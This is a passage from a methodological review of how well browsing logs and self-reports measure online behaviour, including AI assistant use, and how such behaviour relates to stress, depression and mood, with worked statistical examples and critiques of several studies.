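| Visits to those sites where the page's text was political | 2.53% |
| Visits to any site where the page's text was political | 11.98% |

Fewer than a third of the visits to news sites involved politics, and almost four fifths of all visits involving politics were to other sites. A researcher who used the list of news sites to identify political visits would therefore have counted many irrelevant visits and missed most of the relevant ones.

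Classifying pages by their text also produces errors. The plug-in's researchers used a dictionary of political terms, which scored 0.82 to 0.84 on a measure similar to the F score above when they tested it on pages from many kinds of site. Most pages are not political, so even a small rate of false alarms would inflate the 11.98%. Commercial labels for single pages are also unreliable. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) examined services that tell advertisers which articles are unsafe to advertise beside. Two of them, IAS and Oracle, disagreed in 141 of the 216 instances where they could be compared.

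The page text also has to be available. Researchers who have only addresses can fetch the pages later, as Pew did with search results, but in one earlier study a quarter of the pages could not be retrieved. WebTrack avoids this problem by saving each page during the visit, but like other trackers it skipped sensitive sites, which in its case included medical services and messaging as well as banks and email.

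### How two opposite effects can add up to nothing

A category that combines several activities can hide an effect completely, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose people use one assistant for two things. They spend A hours a month on chores, such as rewriting emails, and B hours on long talks about their worries. Their stress score is

S = c + aA + bB + e

where c is a constant and e stands for everything else that affects stress and has nothing to do with A or B. Let each hour of chores lower stress by 0.03 points and each hour of talks raise it by 0.12, so a = −0.03 and b = +0.12. All the numbers in this example are invented.

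The log gives only the total, H = A + B. If a researcher fits a straight line to stress against total hours, its slope is the covariance of S and H divided by the variance of H. When A and B are uncorrelated, this becomes

slope = [a × Var(A) + b × Var(B)] / [Var(A) + Var(B)]

The slope is therefore an average of the two effects, weighted by how much of the variance in hours each use accounts for. If chores hold 80% of the variance and talks hold 20%, then

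slope = (−0.03 × 0.8) + (0.12 × 0.2) = −0.024 + 0.024 = 0

The slope is exactly zero, even though every hour of use affects stress. A larger sample would only make the researcher more certain of the zero. When someone goes from no talks to 20 hours a month, their stress rises by 2.4 points.

The weights depend on the variance in hours, not the number of hours. If everybody spent ten hours a month on chores, chores would have no influence on the slope, and it would be +0.12. Two teams could therefore study the same assistant, with the same effects on everyone, and publish opposite conclusions because their participants differed. The slope is −0.015 among people for whom talks account for 10% of the variance, and +0.03 among people for whom they account for 40%.

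The exact zero also requires the two uses to be uncorrelated. If people who do more chores also talk more, the formula gains a term for the covariance:

slope = [a × Var(A) + b × Var(B) + (a + b) × Cov(A, B)] / [Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 × Cov(A, B)]

With a correlation of 0.5 and the original 80% and 20%, the slope is about +0.013, which is still a poor guide to either effect. Real effects will rarely cancel exactly, but even if they cancel only halfway, a study may be too small to detect what is left.

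### Guessing what people use an assistant for

An AI assistant's site is an extreme case of a domain with many uses. Its page addresses usually do not show what a conversation is about, whereas a newspaper's often show whether someone is reading about football or politics. Like a mailbox, a conversation page requires a login, so a researcher cannot fetch it later. Even WebTrack takes only one snapshot per visit, so it can miss text added to the conversation while the page stays open.

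This gap now matters as much as the sorting of news sites. In Lazer and colleagues' data from June 2024 to December 2025, assistants and similar tools made up 2.9% of browsing time on computers, compared with 2.5% for news.

To interpret their main result, Blank and colleagues needed to know why people visited ChatGPT. They compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 in about 43,000 households. People may start using ChatGPT because something else in their life has changed, such as a new course or a lost job. To account for this, the researchers used each household's 2021 browsing to predict how useful ChatGPT would be to it, and estimated the effect of adoption from differences in those predictions. They found that adoption multiplied time on leisure sites by about 4.5, with no significant change in time on productive sites, a category in which they included ChatGPT itself.

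Both estimates are very imprecise. Their standard errors imply a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 to 18 for the leisure figure, and productive time could have fallen by more than half or more than doubled. The researchers think ChatGPT speeds up productive tasks and people spend the time they save on leisure. They regard this as a gain in welfare, but they inferred the gain from an economic model of how people divide their time and did not ask the households how they felt.

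The interpretation would be wrong if people mostly used ChatGPT for fun. The researchers did not have the conversations, so they looked at the sites people visited around the same time. They assumed that people use ChatGPT for a task they are already doing, and that they do the rest of the task online within a short time. They divided the browsing into 3.6 million half-hour intervals and marked those that included a visit to ChatGPT (0.2% in 2023 and 1.1% in 2024). For comparison, they used browsing by households that never visited ChatGPT, matched by age, income, day of the week and time of day.

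In the intervals with ChatGPT, people spent 80.1% of their browsing time on productive sites, 9.5% on mixed-use sites and 7.6% on leisure sites. The productive share was 25.2 percentage points higher than in the comparison households, and the leisure share was 13.7 points lower. ChatGPT users also browsed more productively than other households before ChatGPT existed, but the difference was much smaller then. Sites for coursework, graphic design, writing help and job search were unusually common around ChatGPT visits, while YouTube and Facebook were unusually rare.

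Google.com had by far the largest excess, at 16 percentage points. If the researchers had labeled it mixed-use instead of productive, the 25-point gap would have been closer to 9 points. The coursework sites are strong evidence that many people used ChatGPT for study, but the size of the productive share depends heavily on how google.com is labeled.

Blank and colleagues name two sources of noise in their method. People may do the whole task inside ChatGPT, which leaves no neighbouring visit to interpret, or they may be doing several things at once. They still expect the results to reflect the average purpose of use. That seems reasonable for the average, but less so for the uses that matter most for wellbeing. The method could miss personal conversations more often than practical ones, because someone who wants to talk about a break-up has little reason to open any other site, while someone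 who asks for help with an essay will probably have the course page open.

The data also leave out phones. On a shared computer, if a daughter does her homework and her father talks to an AI assistant ten minutes later, his conversation can be mistaken for homework.

The websites a person visits around the time of a conversation can still provide information that its text lacks. Blank and colleagues give the example of a request for a simple explanation of the Black-Scholes formula, which is used to price financial options. The request could come from a student before an exam, an analyst preparing a presentation or someone gambling with his savings, and the other sites the person had open might show which.

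For the invented participant, the method would find an article about rents and a lamp shop shortly before her 22 minutes with the assistant. Because the scheme counts shopping as productive, the lamp shop would probably lead it to label the session productive. The label would be correct, but only by coincidence, since she used the session to rewrite the email to her landlord.

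## How well logs measure the behaviour itself

After sorting the addresses, a researcher still has thousands of rows per person and needs one number for each person and period. Operationalisation is the set of choices that turns the rows into that number. Some of these choices seem minor but can change the result. Suppose the invented participant opens the assistant three times in one evening, at 20:00, 20:20 and 21:10, for five minutes each. Her breaks last 15 and 45 minutes. The researcher has to decide how long a break must be to end a session. If sessions are timed from first page to last, that decision also affects her total measured time on the assistant.

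| Break that ends a session | Sessions | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 75 minutes |

The totals differ by a factor of five, although all three rules are in common use and the evening is the same.

### One job search, 10,080 measures

Ochoa and Revilla (2025), in *Variability of a job search indicator induced by operationalization decisions*, tested how much such choices matter. They used the logs of 600 members of Netquest's Spanish panel to measure how intensively each person had looked for work. All 600 had visited job-search sites or apps on at least five days between March and November 2023.

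They started with eight metrics. Four were the time per day spent on sessions on job sites, on any of the sites' pages, on pages with job offers and on application pages. The other four were the number of each per day. The researchers then varied the rules:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Platforms | Websites, apps or both |
| Break that ends a session | 10, 30 or 60 minutes |
| Shortest visit that counts | No minimum, 2, 5 or 10 seconds |
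| Longest plausible page visit | No maximum, 10, 20 or 30 minutes |
| Visits over the maximum | Delete, or replace with the maximum, the mean or the median |
| Inactivity that ends one job search | Never, 30, 60 or 90 days |

If all 10,080 versions of the measure captured the intensity of a job search, they should correlate strongly with each other. The average correlation was 0.44. Half of the correlations lay between 0.22 and 0.71, and only 26.4% were above 0.70.

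Most of the disagreement came from the choice of metric. Averaged over all the rules, the correlation between two metrics ranged from 0.14, for the number of sessions and the number of applications, to 0.91, for the time spent on pages and the number of pages. The low figure makes sense, because someone who checks for new offers every morning may hardly ever apply. What the researchers counted generally mattered more than whether they counted visits or minutes.

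Of the other rules, the one about inactivity had the largest effect. Splitting searches after 30 days of inactivity raised the eight metrics by 0.21 to 0.65 standard deviations, compared with never splitting them. For example, if someone spends ten hours on job sites in the first ten days of March and another ten hours in the first ten days of October, they average about five minutes a day when this is counted as one 224-day search, but an hour a day when it is counted as two ten-day searches.

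Limits on long visits changed no metric by more than 0.045 standard deviations, although researchers often worry about pages that people leave open while away. How visits over the limit were treated made no significant difference either. Ignoring visits under ten seconds had a larger effect, lowering page counts by 0.23 standard deviations. Ochoa and Revilla attribute the larger effect to very short visits being much more common than very long ones.

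The choice of metric can also reverse a finding. Averaged over all versions, men spent more time in sessions on job sites (164 seconds a day against 125), but women opened more application pages (0.29 a day against 0.21). The difference between men and women was statistically significant in 16.7% of the versions based on session time and in none of those based on time on application pages, so a researcher who tried enough versions could publish either result.

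Ochoa and Revilla had no outside measure of how hard people had searched, so they could not tell which versions were best. The low correlations do not prove that most versions are bad, because browsing offers and applying for jobs may be different activities grouped under a single label such as "job search intensity". The label "AI use" could hide similar differences, since someone who sends forty short messages and someone who spends an hour reading one long answer are both heavy users by some metric.

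### High reliability, low validity

Bosch had earlier done a similar exercise with news for his doctoral thesis, *Challenging the gold standard* (Bosch Jover, 2023). He built thousands of measures of media exposure from tracking data and found that they had low validity but very high reliability. According to Ochoa and Revilla, he compared 2,631 ways of measuring exposure to hard news in Spain, Portugal and Italy, varying choices such as the list of news sites and the minimum time that counted as exposure. He judged validity by how well each measure predicted political knowledge, which he tested with four questions about how institutions work and who was in government.

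This combination is possible because people's browsing habits are stable. A man who opens a newspaper's site each morning for the football results will get nearly the same high score for news exposure every month.

Predicting quiz answers was a hard test of validity. People also learn who is in government from television and their families, so even a perfect record of online news would predict the answers only moderately. But the versions of the news measure also agreed poorly with each other, which does not depend on the quiz. Bosch and Revilla found an average correlation of 0.40 between them, close to the 0.44 for job search. Ochoa and Revilla say that 26.4% of correlations were above 0.70 for the news measures as well as for their own. But they also put the upper quartile for the news data at 0.63, which is hard to reconcile with that figure because at most a quarter of the correlations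 could then exceed 0.70.

A third Spanish study added labels from language models to the list of choices. In *Innovating the measurement of parental digital behavior*, Claassen and Revilla wanted to measure how much people used the internet as parents or expectant parents, for example to read about infant nutrition. They had about 183,000 website visits, search terms and app uses from 800 Netquest panel members, and knew from surveys which members had or were expecting a child. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, sorted the records into topics such as health and products, or marked them as unrelated if they were, for example, news about a pregnant celebrity.

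The models gave different labels to about 40% of the unique records. A Spanish speaker also labelled a sample by hand. The kappa between her labels and Llama's was 0.82 for apps, 0.60 for search terms and 0.52 for websites, while for Mistral it was 0.91, 0.49 and 0.34. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous records. A pregnancy-tracking app has an obvious purpose, while a visit to a school's website could come from a parent, a teacher or a neighbour.

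Claassen and Revilla combined the choices of record, model, topic and counting rule into 130 measures meant to reflect parental browsing. They tested how much of the variance in each measure they could explain with parenthood, age, gender, education and signs of incomplete tracking. The adjusted R², the explained share with a penalty for the number of predictors, ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Three quarters of the measures did not exceed 0.05, and for the worst ones, knowing whether someone had a baby did not help predict the measure.

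The best measure was time spent in health apps. Measures based only on apps did better than those that combined all types of record, and relative measures, such as the share of a person's visits that concerned parenting, did better than absolute ones. Claassen and Revilla think relative measures partly make up for missing data. If a woman pauses her tracker for a week, her parenting visits and her total visits both fall, so the share changes less than the count. The choice between the two models made no significant difference, despite their disagreements over labels.

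The surveys recorded only whether people were parents, and parents differ in how often they read about children, so the 81% of variance that an R² of 0.19 leaves unexplained need not be error. Still, only some of the measures built from the same logs were related to parenthood, and a researcher without the survey answers could not have told which ones.

### What people report about the same behaviour

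Self-reports offer an independent check on logs, although most researchers have used logs to check self-reports. Across 44 studies with 52,007 participants, Parry and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged media use (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), which means the two measures share about 14% of their variance (0.38² = 0.14). No newer meta-analysis seems to have replaced this estimate. *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children*, from September 2026, still cites a meta-analysis with this conclusion as its evidence that self-reports and logs are not interchangeable.

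Of the 49 comparisons between average reported and logged use, 23 showed over-reporting and 23 under-reporting. The pooled reported average was 1.21 times the logged one, but the interval of 0.94 to 1.54 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed percentage. Questionnaires about problematic use, which ask about things like losing control over one's phone, tracked the amount of use even less closely, with an average correlation with logs of 0.25.

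The correlations varied widely between studies, and Parry and colleagues could not explain why. They found no evidence that the correlations depended on whether people reported minutes or counts, or on how the researchers logged the behaviour. Of the 66 correlations, 49 were for phones, two for the internet and only one for computers, so the average may not hold for browsing on a laptop. The people in such studies are also unusual in having supplied their records, since Griffiths and colleagues cite compliance rates of only 13 to 35% when researchers ask participants to find and upload the usage records on their phones.

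Forgetting is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because asking people several times a day did not remove most of it. *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity* compares adolescents' reports of their time on social media with logs. The correlation was 0.44 across people, only slightly better than the average in the meta-analysis, and 0.30 from one moment to another within the same person. The adolescents reported about 14 minutes of social media per hour, and the logs showed six.

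Something other than forgetting must therefore explain why the adolescents' answers differed from the logs. The adolescents may have had a poor sense of time, counted apps that the researchers did not, or used devices without a tracker. They may also have partly reported their usual use instead of their use in the last hour. Stable differences between people accounted for 52% of the variance in the answers but only 24% of the variance in the logs, which would fit this last explanation.

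Average reported use can match average logged use much more closely than individuals' reports match their own logs. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, phones recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use, and the adolescents reported 1.63 hours when asked just after the tracking period. When asked about the past year, they reported 1.44 hours. Such close averages support using self-reports to estimate adolescents' use as a group, but they would also occur if half the adolescents reported an hour too much and half an hour too little.

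*Measuring smartphone use* (2024) grouped people into types of user by their survey answers and then, separately, by their logs. The two methods produced similar types but placed few of the same people in each. The match between answers and logs also varied with age, gender and education. These mismatches matter for research on stress and mood because it relates each person's use to that person's state.

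It also matters whether people's errors are related to how they feel. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the accuracy of people's estimates depended on their wellbeing. Unhappy people might then report more screen time than others even if their phones recorded the same amount.

### Five activities, five methods

A correlation between survey answers and logs cannot show which of them is wrong. *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys* (Cernat, Keusch and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a multitrait-multimethod model, which allows for error in both. The model requires measuring several things (the traits) in several ways (the methods).

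The traits were five smartphone activities: making calls, texting, taking photos, using social media and browsing the web. Three of the methods were survey questions, one with five frequency options, one with seven, and one that asked for hours and minutes per day. The other two were tracker records of how many times a person did each activity and its total duration over the 30 days before the first interview. The analysis covered 1,815 members of a German online panel who answered two surveys in August and September 2021. The researchers randomly assigned each person one form of question in the first survey and a different one in the second.

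In its basic form the model is

y_mt = T_t + M_m + ε_mt

Here y_mt is a person's score for activity t by method m. T_t is the part that all methods pick up, such as the person's actual social media use. M_m is what method m adds to all of their scores. A habit of ticking "very often" raises their answers for every activity, and an untracked second phone lowers all their logged scores. ε_mt is random error in one score, for instance from misreading the question about photos. The model also estimates how strongly each score depends on T and M, which this short form leaves out.

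If the three parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

Var(y_mt) = Var(T_t) + Var(M_m) + Var(ε_mt)

The researchers see only the total on the left, but they can estimate the parts from how the scores vary together. A person's answer about social media and her logged social media use have only T in common, so their covariance gives the variance of T. Her answers about social media and about photos on the same scale have M in common. They may also be related because some people do more of everything on their phones, so the model lets the five traits correlate. The remaining variance is random error.

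As an invented example, suppose that answers and logged scores for social media both have a variance of 100, that their covariance is 35, and that the method accounts for 15 units of the variance in the answers. Then 35% of the variance in the answers is valid, 15% comes from the method and the remaining 50% is random error.

In the real data, the valid share was also around 35% on average, across all activities and methods. For comparison, Cernat and colleagues cite an average quality of 0.64 for 2,460 survey questions in other studies. Logs were better measures than questions overall, and logged duration was the best. The question with seven options was the best of the three survey forms. Social media use and web browsing were measured better than calls, texting and photos.

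The logs were particularly poor at measuring texting and photo-taking, probably partly because the trackers recorded which app someone opened but not what she did in it. A message sent inside Instagram would look like social media use, and opening the camera to scan a bill would look like taking a photo.

The model assumes that all five methods measure the same thing, but Cernat and colleagues came to doubt this. The two logged measures agreed well with each other, and the three questions agreed with each other to a lesser extent, but for many activities the correlations between questions and logs were close to zero. When the researchers ran the model separately for each source, the estimated quality was much higher. The 35% could therefore mean that both sources measure the same thing badly, or that they measure different things fairly well, such as actual use and people's perception of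 it.

But the separate estimates are probably too favourable. If someone's main phone has no tracker, her count and duration will both be too low, and because they agree, the logs will look more accurate than they are. The true values may lie between the two sets of results, but the model cannot show where.

The company respondi/Bilendi owns the panel and also supplied the logs for the German study of stress by Belal and colleagues. That study is likely to have some of the same errors, although it also covered computers and concentrated on websites and apps, which are easier to measure than calls or photos.

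### The people whose logs were almost empty

A related German project gives a better idea of which source was wrong. Pankowska, Cernat and colleagues (2025), in *Using hidden Markov models to assess and correct for measurement error*, studied how often people used Facebook. A hidden Markov model treats the true frequency, such as daily, weekly or no use, as a state that nobody observes directly. It estimates the probability that a person moves from one state to another between two points in time, and how often a measure is wrong given the true state.

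With a survey answer and a log for each point in time, the usual form of the model assumes that

P(answer, log | state) = P(answer | state) × P(log | state)

The assumption is that, among people who really use Facebook every day, a wrong answer is no more likely when the log is also wrong. Researchers can then use repeated measurements to estimate the errors in both sources without a perfect measure to compare them with, but the estimates can be misleading if the assumption is false.

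The logs severely underestimated Facebook use for a third of the sample, especially when the trackers did not cover all the relevant devices. An earlier conference version, *Measuring Facebook use* (Pankowska, Bach and colleagues, 2024), reports that answers and logs were fairly consistent for about two thirds of the participants. The others were very likely to report daily use, while their logs showed almost none.

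Some participants also donated the data that Facebook held on them, which do not depend on a tracker, and these data supported the view that the logs were incomplete. Without them, the result could also mean that a third of people greatly exaggerate how often they use Facebook. The survey question was also easy to answer, because most people know whether they open Facebook every day, even if they don't know how many minutes they spend there.

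### Reported and logged use of AI

Emily McKinley and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI tools in a 2025 study. Dolan (2025) reports in *Most people rarely use AI* that 499 students and 455 other adults shared up to 90 days of Chrome browsing history. The researchers counted visits to a list of well-known sites, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, as AI use. On average, these sites accounted for 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the other adults' visits, and a small number of people made most of the visits to them.

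The researchers asked the adults outside the universities how often they used AI, and the answers had a correlation of 0.329 with the browsing data. If all 455 answered, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.41. This range includes the 0.38 from the meta-analysis, so there is no sign that people report their use of AI less accurately than their use of other media. Still, the two measures share only about 11% of their variance.

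Errors in the log could explain much of the gap between reported and logged AI use. The browsing histories had the usual omissions, such as phone apps, other browsers and AI features inside other software. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day, but only in the phone app, would correctly report daily use and have no AI visits in the log.

The way AI use was measured adds more noise. The main measure was the share of all visits that went to AI sites, while the question was about how often people used AI. Someone with ten ChatGPT visits among 500 page visits has a share of 2%, while someone with 50 among 10,000 has a share of 0.5%. If the researchers used this share in the comparison, the second person would have a lower score despite visiting ChatGPT five times as often. Relative measures worked well for parental browsing, but they cannot correct for use that happens mostly in an app outside the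 log. Visits are also a crude unit for conversations, because a long exchange may produce no more page visits than a single question.

People can also misreport their use. They may forget short requests, interpret "often" differently, or not realise that a feature they use is AI. Some may hide their use because they think it looks lazy, while others may exaggerate it to seem up to date. Most people's logged use was also close to zero, so it varied little between them, and a few heavy users could have had a large influence on the correlation. Random error in the answers or the logs would lower the correlation too. The study cannot separate these explanations, and a correlation of 0.329 could result from accurate answers and poor logs or from the reverse.

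Data from the provider would remove several of these problems. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared anonymised ChatGPT histories with survey answers at the group level, but did not link each person's answers to their own history. As with adolescents' screen time, a good match at the group level would not show that individuals report their use accurately.

### When a log should be the standard

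Parry and colleagues acknowledge that logs have gaps and may count background activity as use, but still expect them to be more accurate than self-reports. They therefore interpret the low correlations as strong evidence against self-reports. Cernat and colleagues advise against using logs as a gold standard. The Facebook study supports their advice, because a researcher who trusted its logs would have wrongly concluded that a third of participants could not report their own behaviour.

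Logs should be the standard for some questions. A tracker that covers all of a person's devices records her minutes on a named site far more accurately than she can remember them, and the same is true of a provider's usage log for the number of messages she sent from her account. Neither record captures all of her AI use, and a simple question such as "Do you use an AI assistant every day?" may measure that more accurately than a log of one browser. For broader concepts such as job search or news exposure, a log-based measure needs as much validation as a new questionnaire.

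Cernat and colleagues suggest combining logs and self-reports, using the multitrait-multimethod model to correct the errors in each. This would be the best solution if both measured the same behaviour, but their own results call that into question. A simpler precaution is to compare the two for each person before the analysis, and to treat a woman's use of an assistant as unknown, not zero, if she reports daily use but her browsing log contains none.

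## How closely browsing follows reported stress and mood

Even a perfect record of browsing can stand in for stress only if stressed people browse differently from calm people. Few studies have had the data to test whether they do. Belal and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used real browsing data, one with 92 participants and the other with 107.

### Small differences in a large sample

Belal and colleagues invited everyone in the German tracking panel run by the company Bilendi, and 1,490 people completed the first questionnaire. Over seven months, trackers recorded their browsing and they could answer six monthly questionnaires, each including the ten-item Perceived Stress Scale. The researchers excluded 53 people whose answers about gender or income were too rare to analyse, and about 23% of the rest had dropped out by the sixth questionnaire. Excluding people with too little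 usable browsing left 656 mobile users with 2,600 questionnaires and 526 desktop users with 1,713.

For each questionnaire, they added up the hours the person had spent on each category of site or app in the previous 30 days and, separately, in the previous two days. They then fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which is a regression for data in which the same people answer several times:

stress_ij = β₀ + β₁x₁_ij + … + βₙxₙ_ij + u_i + ε_ij

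Here stress_ij is person i's score on questionnaire j, and each x is a predictor, such as hours of shopping. Each β is the difference in stress associated with one more unit of that predictor when the others stay the same. The term u_i is how far person i's usual score lies above or below the score predicted from the x's, and ε_ij is the remaining difference in a particular month.

The researchers compared two versions of the model. The first included total time online and the difference between daytime and night-time hours, and the second replaced total time with the categories. Both adjusted for gender, age, income and survey wave. Total time on either kind of device had no detectable association with stress. The table shows the second version for mobile devices and the 30-day window, with the coefficients multiplied by ten.

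| Ten more hours in 30 days of | Difference in stress score (scale 0 to 40) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | +0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Entertainment | +0.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Social media | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Messaging | 0.0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Games | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| Productivity | −0.3 | −0.6 to 0.0 |
| News | −0.3 | −0.9 to 0.3 |

Only shopping and productivity were statistically significant, and both barely. Ten more hours of shopping a month, or 20 minutes a day, was associated with a 0.4-point difference in the questionnaire score. A one-point difference, the smallest possible change on one of the ten questions, would correspond to about 25 more hours. Women scored 1.7 points higher than men, a difference equal to that associated with 42 more hours of shopping.

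The categories also explained little of the variation in stress. The variance of the leftover term ε was 11.67 in the first version and 11.65 in the second, so the model's typical error for a given month stayed at about 3.4 points. The variance of u, the stable differences between people, fell from 36.54 to 36.48. The improvement was not significant in a formal comparison. On desktops, the leftover variance went from 11.10 to 11.09, and no category was significant.

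Belal and colleagues argue that the detailed version still gave important information about a nuanced relationship. They may be right, because a test of all the categories together can miss one that matters. But two categories that barely pass the threshold are weak evidence when all seven together don't improve the model.

### From the full sample to the headline findings

The paper's conclusion lists social media among the activities linked to higher stress, but the coefficient in the full sample is zero to two decimal places. The link comes from three subgroups: people aged 30 to 45 (on desktops, with the two-day window), one income group that the paper calls the highest in its results section and the lowest in its discussion, and mobile users with high stress. Among those mobile users, 50 more hours of social media a month went with a stress score about one point higher.

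The last of these is hard to interpret because of how the researchers chose the high-stress group. The published paper defines it as people who scored above 26 in any wave. *Stress Bytes* (Belal, Luong and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, instead requires a score above 26 in each wave. Under the "any" rule, someone who scored 27 one month and 13 the next would be in both the high-stress and low-stress groups. The preprint also reports 94 people and 197 questionnaires in the mobile high-stress group, or about two questionnaires each, compared with four each in the full sample. These numbers would fit a rule of keeping only the high-scoring questionnaires, but neither version mentions one.

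All of these rules select people by the outcome, their stress score, which can distort associations. A well-paid man of 65 would normally have a low score, so if he is in the high-stress group, something else is probably causing him stress. In a group selected this way, the causes of stress become related to each other even if they are unrelated in the population. Gender and age clearly predicted stress in the full sample but not in the high-stress group, no doubt partly because the group is so small.

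Belal and colleagues also repeated the analysis for 13 subgroups by stress, gender, age and income, on two kinds of device and with two time windows. Together with the full sample, and counting each kind of use once per analysis, this makes about 530 tests, for which they report no correction. If browsing had nothing to do with stress, about 27 tests would still fall below P = 0.05 by chance, and about 53 below P = 0.10, the threshold the researchers used for "weak" associations. The preprint lists roughly 37 and 67. The tests overlap, so these counts aren't conclusive, but one would expect chance alone to produce most of the listed associations.

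News is the most consistent exception. Of the sixteen listed associations between news and stress, fifteen are negative, so people who read more news were less stressed. The researchers suggest that stressed people avoid the news, which is plausible. But these fifteen results are much weaker evidence than fifteen independent results would be, because the same people are counted in the full sample and again in the groups for their gender, age and income.

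The association with news also comes mostly from the two-day window, in which one more hour went with about half a point less stress on both kinds of device. The stress questionnaire covers the past month, so this window covers only a fifteenth of the period. Belal and colleagues included it because what people do online may affect their stress quickly, and because recent days may strongly influence how someone rates the whole month. But the larger coefficient could also arise because the two days are a small sample of a lasting habit. Someone who reads an extra hour of news every two days reads 15 extra hours in 30 days. At −0.03 points an hour, that comes to −0.45, close to the −0.54 from the two-day window on mobile devices.

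### Differences between people and changes within them

Suppose that people who shop a lot on their phones are more stressed than people who do not, perhaps because many of them have small children and little time to go to the shops. This is a difference between people. Whether one of these parents feels more stressed in a month when she shops more than usual is a separate question about a within-person association, and the answer could be yes, no or the opposite. A researcher can keep the two apart by splitting each person's hours into her own average and her deviation from it:

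stress_ij = β₀ + β_B × (average hours of person i) + β_W × (hours in month j − average hours of person i) + u_i + ε_ij

β_B is the difference between people and β_W the change within a person. Belal and colleagues entered the hours unsplit, which amounts to assuming that the two are equal. If they are not, the published coefficient is a weighted average of both. The weights depend partly on how much people's browsing changes from month to month, which the paper does not report, so a reader cannot tell what the 0.04 for shopping mostly reflects.

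The researchers suggest that browsing data could complement monthly surveys and help people monitor their own habits, citing low cost as one reason. At the rates in their study, the saving is doubtful. Participants received €1 to €3 a month for being tracked and €6 an hour for answering questionnaires. A follow-up questionnaire took about 20 minutes and so cost about €2, and ten questions about stress would cost a fraction of that. A better argument is that a tracker keeps recording between questionnaires without any effort from the participant. But this is useful only if a person's browsing changes when their stress changes, which the study did not test separately.

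In the preprint, Belal and colleagues say that their results also held when they included people with only 70 or 75% of their visits labelled. They also cite evidence that tracked and untracked members of German panels have similar attitudes to privacy, and that such panels' logs prominently feature the country's most visited sites. These checks make it less likely that unusual participants produced the results, but they do not make the associations any larger. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether social media adds to stress or helps people cope with it.

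### The same recruits, with depression as the outcome

A later analysis of the same 1,490 recruits avoids several of these problems. In *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) measured browsing over the same two weeks that their nine-question depression questionnaire asked about. They analysed changes within people separately and corrected their group comparisons for the number of tests. They also kept more participants, 782 on mobile devices and 636 on desktops.

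On mobile devices, people whose average score over the six months indicated at least moderate depression spent 34 minutes a day on social media, compared with 25 minutes for people with minimal symptoms. They also spent more time on messaging and entertainment, and 15% of their activity was between midnight and six in the morning, compared with 11%. These comparisons did not adjust for age, and younger people may both use more social media and report more symptoms. In the regression models, which adjusted for age, night-time activity was still significant, but social media use was not.

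On desktops, the associations were fewer and mostly ran in the other direction. Less time on news and shopping was associated with more physical symptoms, such as fatigue. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tired person may lie down with a phone instead of sitting at a desk. If so, adding up time across devices would hide the change, and depressed people could appear to be online more in a study that tracked only phones and less in one that tracked only laptops.

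The associations were still small. The predictors together explained 3 to 10% of the variance in symptom scores. They included age, gender, income and whether someone is a morning or an evening person, so browsing alone explained less. The regression models tested 13 features against three symptom scores on two kinds of device, for a total of 78 tests, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. Seven tests were significant, when about four would be expected by chance.

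Participants reported more depressive symptoms when their mobile use shifted towards the night more than was usual for them (P = 0.034). Wang and colleagues call this within-person analysis exploratory and underpowered, because about 79% of the variance in symptoms came from stable differences between people. Most participants felt much the same at each of the six questionnaires over six months, so there was little change to explain.

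In the first study, more time on desktop shopping sites was weakly associated with more stress, while in the second it was associated with fewer physical symptoms. These findings could both be true, because the score for physical symptoms leaves out whatever they share with depression in general. But anyone who wanted to use desktop shopping as a sign of poor wellbeing would first have to decide which kind of poor wellbeing they meant.

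The samples also differed, because each team cleaned the logs by its own rules. *Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025), another six-month German study with Bilendi's panel, required mobile users to be active on at least 20 days in every four weeks. Its final sample had 589 mobile and 851 desktop users, over 300 more on desktop than in the stress study.

### Whether the content of a page does better than its category

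Mood may depend more on what a page says than on its category or the time spent reading. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, therefore scored the words on the pages. In their first study, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day on five days and then sent in their browsing history. In the second, 447 people did this once, for 30 minutes.

A program downloaded the text of each page and used a published word list to calculate the share of strongly negative words, such as "despise" and "danger". Participants also filled in questionnaires about symptoms of anxiety, depression, compulsive behaviour and other problems. People who had read more negative text reported more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.127 in the first study and 0.138 in the second. The share of positive words was related to symptoms only in the second study.

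A correlation of 0.13 is easier to judge as a probability. Suppose that both measures follow normal distributions, and take someone whose browsing is more negative than the median. The probability that her symptoms are also above the median is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π = 0.5 + 0.1304/3.1416 ≈ 0.54

Of 100 people with above-median negative browsing, one would expect about 54 to have above-median symptoms, compared with 50 if browsing and symptoms were unrelated. The association may well be real, since it appeared in two separate samples, but it would be almost useless for identifying who is unwell.

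Kelly and Sharot point out that their correlations are about as large as those in studies of social media posts. They think the true relation is probably stronger, because people who know they will hand over their history may browse differently, which adds noise. Other weaknesses in the measure could also hide part of a relation. It covers twenty minutes of browsing, a small part of a day online, and the program could not read password-protected pages. It also relies on a word list that ignores context, so a page about recovering from cancer may score as negative. Still, the word list's scores agreed fairly well with human readers' ratings of how negative a page was (an intraclass correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and better than those of the language model the researchers tried.

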